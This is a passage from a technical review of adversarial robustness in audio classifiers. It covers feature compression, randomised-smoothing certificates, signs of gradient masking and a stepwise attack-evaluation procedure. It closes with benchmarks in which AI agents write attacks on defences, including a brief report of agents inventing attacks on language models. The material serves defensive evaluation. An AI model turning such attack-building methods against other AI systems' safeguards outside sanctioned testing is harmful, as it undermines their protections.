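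Adding a transformation to adversarial training often made the network less accurate. The two smoothing methods and down-sampling each lowered accuracy under PGD by about ten points. With low-pass or band-pass filters, training failed almost completely, and the network classified only about 2% of unaltered test recordings correctly.

The ten points that quantisation appears to add under PGD probably come from the poor stand-in gradient that BPDA supplies. FAKEBOB, which needs no such gradient, did more damage with quantisation than without it, and Carlini-Wagner succeeded with a perturbation almost 10 dB quieter than it needed without quantisation.

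### Feature compression, before and after tuning the attack

Feature compression, the k-means defence mentioned earlier, appears to be clearly the best defence in the table. It replaces groups of similar frames with their averages and gives the network only those averages. The number of groups is a fixed share of the number of frames. The algorithm starts with randomly chosen frames as centres, assigns every frame to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its frames. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

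A ratio of one fifth reduces 100 frames to 20. Averaging five similar frames reduces the typical change by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, if the perturbation changes them in unrelated ways, but not at all if it changes them all in the same way. The attacker therefore wants to change frames that end up in the same group in the same way, but the groups vary with the random starting centres.

The order of the averages varies too, so the network receives the frames partly shuffled. Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute the network's higher accuracy to the variety this randomness adds to the training data. The shuffling may also stop the network from relying on fine timing, which would give the attacker one less thing to manipulate.

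A specially designed attack repeats each adversarial frame several times, so that the clustering should merge the copies back into the frame the attacker wants. On the i-vector model, the clustering recovered nearly the right frames, but in the wrong order. EOT worked better than this attack and was harder to hear.

The 85.50% came from an EOT attack with 50 draws per step. Chen, Zhao and colleagues then tuned the attack on 1,000 of the 2,887 test recordings. They raised the number of draws per step to 275, after which more draws didn't help. Using more than 100 steps made almost no difference, but reducing the step size did. They tuned the attack on plain adversarial training the same way.

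| Model and attack | Draws per step | Step size | Gradient computations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, first attack | 1 | ε/5 | 100 | 53.83% |
| Adversarial training, tuned attack | 1 | ε/40 | 100 | 47.0% |
| Feature compression, first attack | 50 | ε/5 | 5,000 | 85.50% |
| Feature compression, tuned attack | 275 | ε/20 | 27,500 | 60.62% |

Tuning lowered accuracy by 25 points with feature compression and by 7 points without it. This reduced feature compression's lead from 32 points to 13.6, which is still far more than chance would explain with 1,000 recordings.

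Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that smaller steps help because the attack swings back and forth less. But steps can also be too small. A hundred steps of ε/100 can only just move a sample from the centre of the allowed range to its edge, while a hundred steps of ε/40 can move it 2.5 times the budget, enough to cross the whole range. Attacks on feature compression may need larger steps because the gradient is noisier, so some steps cancel out.

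The 60.62% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tuned the number of draws, the number of steps and the step size one at a time, and all the attacks in this test were versions of PGD. A useful further test would start the attack from examples that already fool the plain adversarially trained network, or let the attacker submit the same recording several times.

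The 96.0% under Carlini-Wagner greatly overstates the protection, because it was measured with a margin of 1, where a new random grouping easily undoes the attack. At a margin of 25, the attack succeeded almost every time, with an SNR of 15.6 dB and a PESQ of 1.40. Perturbations at that level are easy to hear, so feature compression forced this attack to be much louder than it had to be against adversarial training alone, where it succeeded at an SNR of 37 dB.

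Training with feature compression also takes a lot of computation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues averaged over ten random draws during training, which raises the number of attack gradients from 77 million to 770 million if every step uses all ten draws.

### Bird sounds and new recording conditions

Adversarial training can also raise accuracy on unaltered recordings. Heinrich and colleagues trained bird classifiers on recordings that mostly feature one bird close to the microphone. They tested the classifiers on seven collections from stationary field recorders, which contain background noise and overlapping bird sounds. They scored each classifier by its mean average precision across species, which measures how well it ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't, and is 1 for a perfect ranking.

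The training loss combines the error on the original spectrogram with a measure of how much the output changes when an attack perturbs the spectrogram. Training also perturbs the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss, to favour weights that still work well after small changes. The attack on the spectrogram takes a single step to save time, and its budget is 0.1 in normalised units.

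The average score over the seven collections rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt, a standard image network, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which compares sounds with learned examples. On one especially noisy collection, AudioProtoPNet's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32. The largest drop for either network was 0.01, on a single collection.

The speaker models lost accuracy on unaltered speech, probably because their training and test recordings were so similar that ordinary training already worked almost perfectly. The bird classifiers were tested on recordings from new microphones and surroundings, where a network that ignores small details may do better. Gains tended to be larger on collections that differed more from the training data, but with seven collections, neither rank correlation (0.43 and 0.75 for the two training methods tested) is statistically significant at the 5% level.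 The comparison also removed the weight perturbation and the spectrogram attack together, so it can't show which of them caused the improvement.

Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.01, AudioProtoPNet's robustness score rose only from 0.03 to 0.15, where 1 means no loss of performance. At 0.05, half the budget used in training, the score was below 0.01 for every network. An attack that only tried to change the network's internal representation gave a much higher score, 0.56, at the same budget. Single-step training may have caused gradient masking, or it may have been too weak. In either case, better accuracy in new surroundings is not evidence of resistance to gradient attacks.

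### Randomised smoothing

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Randomised smoothing provides a lower bound. It replaces a classifier f with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the label k with the highest probability P[f(x + z) = k]

Here z is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every sample. Suppose f gives the correct label for a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The vote then cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 norm below the certified radius

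R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, take this formula from a 2019 proof by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

The proof uses the worst classifier that still labels a share p of the noisy copies correctly. A perturbation δ shifts all the copies by ‖δ‖, and it does the most damage when the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and δ points straight at it. The share of correct votes then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. No other classifier with the same p can do worse, so the guarantee holds however the network works and however accurate the attacker's gradient is.

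At a noise level σ of 0.5, a radius of 0.25 requires the correct label in 69% of the noisy copies, a radius of 1 requires 97.7%, and 1.5 requires 99.87%. Since nobody can test every noise pattern, the defender classifies a large sample of copies and uses a lower confidence bound on p, the true share labelled correctly. Park and colleagues use 10,000 copies and accept a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the bound on p is only 99.93%, which limits the radius to 3.2 times σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 3.8 times σ.

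The classifier also has to work on noisy recordings, or p will be too low. Joshi and colleagues call this the main requirement and fine-tune their smoothed speaker classifier an extra time to meet it. The alternative is to put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier.

### AudioPure's proved 40% and measured 84%

Wu and colleagues used their diffusion purifier AudioPure as such a denoiser for spoken digits. They compared this approach with smoothing the ordinary classifier and with smoothing a classifier trained on noisy recordings, using 100,000 noisy copies per recording. Certified accuracy is the share of recordings for which the vote is correct and the certified radius is at least the stated radius.

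| L2 radius | Ordinary classifier, σ = 0.5 | Noise-trained classifier, σ = 0.5 | AudioPure, σ = 0.5 | AudioPure, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 49% | 45% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 39% | 40% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 12% | 33% | 35% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 23% | 27% | 15% |
| 1.00 | 4% | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| 1.25 | 3% | 6% | 17% | 11% |
| 1.50 | 3% | 3% | 13% | 8% |

A noise level of 0.5 is extreme for sound. If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.1, the noise is 14 dB louder than the speech, so unsurprisingly the vote classifies fewer than half the digits correctly. AudioPure's advantage over noise training is large at a radius of 1.5 but only one point at 0.25. Its main benefit at small radii is that the defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier.

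For one second of audio, a certificate with an L2 radius of 0.253 covers the entire L-infinity budget of 0.002, as well as every other perturbation with the same L2 norm. The largest radius in the table is slightly smaller, at 0.25, where AudioPure's certified accuracy is 40%. Wu and colleagues measured 84% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD for both the L-infinity and L2 budgets.

The 40% and 84% figures describe different systems, so the true robust accuracy does not have to lie between them. The 84% comes from a single pass through a purifier that adds noise of about 0.024 and removes it in three steps. The 40% comes from a vote over copies with about 20 times as much noise, each cleaned in a single step. The proof does not cover the three-step purifier, which has only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

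Smoothing with the purifier's usual noise could not close this gap. With 100,000 copies and a noise level of 0.024, the largest radius it can certify is about 0.09, a little over a third of the 0.253 that the budget requires. Reaching 0.253 takes a noise level of at least 0.066. Levels of 0.1 or 0.2 might give a certified accuracy above 40% at that radius, since they obscure the speech less than 0.5 does, but Wu and colleagues certified only with 0.5 and 1.0.

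Robustness is harder to certify for longer recordings. If an attacker changes every sample by the maximum the L-infinity budget allows, the L2 norm of the perturbation grows with the square root of the recording's length. Covering a budget of 0.002 therefore requires a certified L2 radius of 0.51 for four seconds of audio and 0.88 for twelve. Adversarial training doesn't inherently get harder with length in this way, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

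### What a certified radius refers to

Certified accuracy can look far better if the required radius is tiny. Park and colleagues, for example, smoothed classifiers for 12 speech-command categories and 50 kinds of environmental sound, and counted every correctly classified recording with a certified radius above zero.

| Sounds | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Median radius | SNR at that radius |
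|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands, 1 second | 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.0080 | 84.0 dB |
| Speech commands, 1 second | 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.0640 | 65.9 dB |
| Environmental sounds, 5 seconds | 0.0025 | 68.70% | 0.0080 | 91.0 dB |
| Environmental sounds, 5 seconds | 0.02 | 65.53% | 0.0640 | 72.9 dB |

Every median radius in the table is 3.2 times σ, the largest radius that can be proved with 10,000 copies. The medians therefore reflect the number of copies rather than the classifiers' robustness, which explains why two such different tasks have identical values. More noise would have tested the classifiers' limits better.

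Park and colleagues use the SNRs to show that the same radius can correspond to different noise levels relative to the signal. The SNRs in the table are consistent with recordings scaled to an RMS of 1, and a fivefold difference in length would produce the 7 dB difference between the two tasks. On the scale used elsewhere here, a radius of 0.064 becomes 0.0064 for speech with an RMS of 0.1, about a fortieth of the 0.253 needed to cover the common budget. The 92.10% is therefore a much weaker guarantee than AudioPure's 40%.

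Preprocessing after the noise is added also changes what a certificate covers. When Park and colleagues clipped each noisy sample to between -1 and 1, certified accuracy at the lowest noise level fell to 80.05% for speech commands and 53.70% for environmental sounds. Because the recordings have an RMS of 1, much of the sound itself lies outside that range. Clipping changed the speech recordings about 270 times as much as the noise did, so it probably damaged the speech more than it affected the smoothing. The proof is still valid, but it covers the classifier and the clipping together, so a system that does not clip would need its own certificate.

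Smoothing can also happen after feature extraction. With noise of 0.02 on log-mel features, certified accuracy on environmental sounds was 68.42%, about three points higher than with noise on the waveform. On speech commands, it was half a point lower. These certificates cover changes to the spectrogram. A tiny change to the waveform can move a quiet band's log power far outside the certified region, so higher certified accuracy here does not mean better protection against an attacker who changes the sound.

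### Speakers, sentences and synthetic voices

Speaker recognition needs a different form of smoothing because it usually compares a recording's embedding with those of enrolled speakers instead of choosing from fixed labels. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2024) averages the embeddings of many noisy copies of the recording. It computes confidence intervals for the distance from this average to each enrolled speaker, picks the two closest speakers, and derives a lower bound on the perturbation radius within which the closest speaker stays the closest.

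In a simple version of the argument, every embedding has length 1, and a perturbation δ can move the average embedding by at most 0.8 × ‖δ‖/σ. The distance to each speaker then changes by at most the same amount, so the closest speaker stays the closest if the second closest is farther away by more than twice that amount. With σ = 0.01 and a gap of 0.4 between the two distances, the certified radius is 0.4 × 0.01 / 1.6, or 0.0025. In tests with several speaker models on the VoxCeleb collections, Korzh and colleagues report better certificates than existing methods for embeddings give.

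*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) certified a small speaker classifier with three convolutional layers before Korzh and colleagues published what they describe as the first work on provable robustness for speaker recognition. The earlier classifier split recordings by the speaker's gender before identifying the speaker, which raised certified accuracy. It only had to recognise a fixed set of speakers, so it avoided the enrolment problem that Korzh and colleagues address.

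Speech recognition is harder to certify because the output is a whole sentence. If a recogniser gets each of ten words right in 90% of the noisy copies, and the errors are independent, only 35% of the copies produce the correct sentence. A vote on whole sentences then has no majority to certify, even though a vote on each word would. Park and colleagues cite *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* as adapting smoothing to such sequences.

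For deepfake detectors, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, bound a different quantity: the chance of an error when the change to the recording is random. The change may be a filter with random settings, for example, and a version of the method covers synthetic voices from a speech generator. Let Z be the probability that the detector gives to the correct class after a random change. For any negative number t,

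P[Z < ½] ≤ E[exp(t · Z)] · exp(−t/2)

where E is the average over the random changes. This holds because exp(t · (Z − ½)) is always positive and exceeds 1 whenever Z is below one half, so its average can't be smaller than the error probability. The method chooses the t that gives the lowest bound.

Suppose Z is 0.9 for 99% of the changes and 0.4 for the other 1%. The true error rate is 1%, and the best bound is about 4.1%, at t ≈ −12. In practice the average is unknown, so Kushnir and colleagues estimate it from several batches of random changes, take the largest batch average and add a safety margin. They also calculate the chance that the result is still too low.

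The method needs only the detector's outputs, and it can cover speech generators that were not in the detector's training data. However, an attacker with the gradient doesn't choose changes at random. Whisper tolerated random noise but not PGD, so even an excellent bound for random noise may give no protection against a gradient attack.

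## How can real robustness be told from masked gradients?

A certificate guarantees robustness only within its radius. Beyond that radius, robust accuracy depends on the attack, and it can be high either because the model resists perturbations or because the attack had a poor gradient. Athalye and colleagues describe four warning signs of a poor gradient, each based on comparing attacks whose relative strength is known in advance.

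### The four warning signs

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. With full access to the model, many small steps should always beat one large step. If they don't, the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient and run the black-box attack, so extra access can't be a disadvantage.
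- An attack with no distortion limit fails on some recordings. Such an attacker could replace the recording with a different one, so the success rate should reach 100%.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the budget.

Every masking defence Athalye and colleagues knew of in 2018 showed at least one sign on the list, but they warn that the list may not cover every case. A badly configured attack can also produce a sign. For example, PGD with a step size equal to its budget can get stuck on a model with good gradients.

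Random search is a weak test for audio because a waveform has so many dimensions. In the linear model with 16,000 weights, the best of 100,000 random-sign changes would typically shift the score by about 0.011, compared with 0.32 for the change aligned with the gradient. Random search would therefore find no adversarial examples for most fragile audio models, whether or not their gradients are masked.

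### The signs in speaker and codec tests

*Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* checked for three of the four signs of gradient masking and found none. PGD did more damage than FGSM, and accuracy approached zero as the budget grew. PGD examples made on an undefended network left accuracy at 97.58%, so the black-box attack was weaker than the white-box one.

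The black-box check was too easy to pass. The transferred examples had almost no effect on the network's accuracy, which was 97.68% on unaltered speech. A query attack such as FAKEBOB would have been a harder test. The study did not report a random search, which probably would have found little.

A variant of the black-box check reveals the poor BPDA gradient in the codec results from Chen, Zhao and colleagues. Adapting to constant-rate AAC helped the black-box attack FAKEBOB but not the white-box attacks FGSM and PGD, although a white-box attacker should benefit from knowing about the codec at least as much as a black-box attacker does. Comparing only the strongest attack of each kind would have missed this, because PGD that ignored the codec did more damage than FAKEBOB.

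However, a defence that spoils both the gradient and the scores, as some codecs and random defences do, might show no black-box warning sign.

### Why passing every check proves nothing

Feature compression combined with adversarial training passed the same three checks, even though its measured robust accuracy was far too high. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM or FAKEBOB did, and a high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack with no distortion limit succeeded almost every time, but tuning PGD lowered accuracy by another 25 points.

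*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports similar cases among image classifiers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, except in the column for PGD without a limit. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks. The last column gives Gomes's proposed measure of masking.

| Training method | FGSM | PGD | Query attack | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack | FGSM-PGD similarity |
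|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |

Adversarial interpolation shows a clear warning sign, because PGD without a limit still left 4% accuracy. Feature scattering shows almost no warning sign, since the query attack's half-point lead is too small to mean much, yet AutoAttack left accuracy 28.5 points lower than PGD did. Gradient clipping shows no warning sign, yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

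The hybrid speaker defence uses feature scattering as part of its training attack, which is a reason to test it further. Reassuringly, it held up almost as well against attacks using the Carlini-Wagner margin as against those using cross-entropy, unlike the speaker network trained on feature scattering alone.

The checks only compare attacks with each other, so they can't reveal a weakness that all the attacks share. Athalye and colleagues also point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

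### Measuring the degree of masking

Gomes wanted a measure of how strongly a model masks its gradients instead of a yes-or-no check. One of the two best candidates was the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find:

similarity = (δ_FGSM · δ_PGD) / (‖δ_FGSM‖ × ‖δ_PGD‖)

In the earlier two-sample classifier, FGSM produced the change (2, 2) and PGD ended at (2, −1). Their cosine similarity is 2 / (√8 × √5), or about 0.32. A linear model would score 1, because its gradient is the same everywhere. The other measure compares the directions of consecutive PGD steps. Both measures need much less computation than AutoAttack.

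Low similarity doesn't prove masking, though. The undefended network in the table scored 0.06, lower than any of the defended ones. Gomes also notes that the scores depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust model as a reference.

High similarity doesn't rule out masking either. Suppose a codec delays the sound before it reaches a linear classifier. BPDA with the identity function would then give the same wrong gradient at every step, so FGSM and PGD would agree perfectly and both could fail.

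### Why adaptive attacks still failed

By 2020 nearly all developers of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, whereas almost none had in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. Their attacks required no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the developers' own.

Developers of new defences often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some attacks left out part of the defence, and others added loss terms that made the optimisation harder. Several used a loss that did not reliably indicate whether the attack had succeeded, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed.

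For example, suppose a classifier gives the correct label a score of 5 and the next label a score of 1. One perturbation changes these scores to 2 and 1, and another changes them to 4 and 4.5. Only the second causes an error. An attack would select it by minimising the Carlini-Wagner margin, but not by minimising the correct label's score alone.

An attacker who has the model's weights may still do better without backpropagation. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input could change which values were kept, so a gradient computed at one point was useless even a short distance away. The researchers found that query attacks, which use only the model's outputs, can sometimes optimise such functions better than gradient-based attacks.

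They concluded that researchers cannot automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences.

### Standard attack suites and random defences

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, presented in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), to reduce the need for manual tuning. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and the query-based Square Attack. They considered the suite suitable for random defences when they averaged 20 gradients at each step.

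Later tests contradict that. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that AutoAttack did much worse than a basic EOT attack against image classifiers that randomly transform their inputs. AutoAttack's mode for random defences did even worse than its standard mode, leaving accuracy above 83%.

Too few random draws may be part of the reason. Feature compression in speaker recognition needed about 275 draws per step. But the special mode used 20 draws and the standard mode only 10, so the number of draws can't explain why the special mode was worse. The special mode also runs only the two PGD attacks, and noise in the loss may disrupt their automatic step-size rules.

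AutoAttack can also fail on models without randomness. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, describes a model that kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced its accuracy to 7.40%. The leaderboard flags such entries as possibly needing an adaptive attack.

### An evaluation procedure for audio

The lessons from image defences and the faults specific to audio suggest the following order of work.

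1. State the budget and its units, such as 0.002 on a scale from -1 to 1. Give the recordings' length and loudness too, because L2 budgets and SNR depend on them.
2. Differentiate the whole chain from the waveform to the loss, including resampling, normalisation and the front-end. Check that the rewritten system gives the same outputs as the real one.
3. Verify the gradient numerically. For a small number h and a direction u, (loss(x + hu) − loss(x − hu)) / 2h should be close to the gradient multiplied by u. Fix the random draw for both evaluations if the defence is random. If the gradient comes from a stand-in, use steps as large as the attack's and check that the real loss usually rises.
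4. Attack the defence as a whole. The loss should cover every part that affects the decision, such as a detector that can reject the recording. Start with the simplest loss that rewards only real success.
5. Raise the number of steps and random draws until accuracy stops falling. Increase them together as well as separately, because a long attack with a noisy gradient can level off too early.
6. Vary the step size. The number of steps multiplied by the step size should be at least twice the budget, so that a sample can cross the whole allowed range. Repeat the attack from several random starting points.
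7. Add query attacks and examples transferred from similar models, including an undefended copy. Count a recording as robust only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but fool different recordings, the combined robust accuracy could be as low as 20%.
8. Save each example as a 16-bit file, load it again and score it on the real system. Check that it is still within the budget. If the defence is random, classify the file several times and report how often at least one attempt succeeds.

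The order matters because a fault in an early step can make every later result look reassuring. For instance, step 5 can't correct a gradient that stops at the resampler. The full sequence of steps gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a much more credible one than a single PGD run.

### Automating the search for attacks

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly automates adaptive attacks with a program that searches through combinations of known attack techniques. On 24 defences, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten models and did about as well or better on the rest. However, it can only combine techniques that people have given it.

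An AI agent can also read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. Each agent received the defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if its attack cut accuracy to less than half the original. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 published defences, the most of any agent, and 13 of the 24 simplified ones. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified ones.

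The agents worked in four stages, which show where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the published defences.

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an input | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Run a useful FGSM attack | 13 |
| Break it with an iterative attack | 11 |

Most of the failures happened before the attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. In one case, an agent replaced a non-differentiable operation's gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which isn't zero but is unrelated to where the adversarial examples are. The numerical check in step 3 would have caught this. When a defence obfuscated its gradients and FGSM worked but PGD didn't, the agent never found the right fix.

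These scores come from models released by early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that every evaluation of a defence should include such a search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms such as PGD break adversarial-example defences more reliably than people working by hand, while human experts still often beat automated attacks on language models.

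Newer tools also screen for masking before they run computationally demanding attacks. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines more than 50 attacks with two quick tests, one for masked gradients and one that estimates robustness from how well a model's internal features separate the categories. Gradient masking was present in 92% of the configurations that the screening flagged. That figure doesn't show how many masked models the screening missed, which matters more to someone whose model wasn't flagged. Talluri validated the tool on image classifiers, and only two of its attacks are for audio.

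SpeakerGuard combines models, datasets, attacks, defences, BPDA and EOT for speaker recognition. It makes evaluations easier to repeat, but researchers still have to choose and tune the attacks. Unlike *AutoAdvExBench*, it doesn't test whether an AI agent can break a defence from its code. An audio version of that benchmark could use the same scoring rule, but it would also need to check each saved file against the budget and run it through the original front-end.
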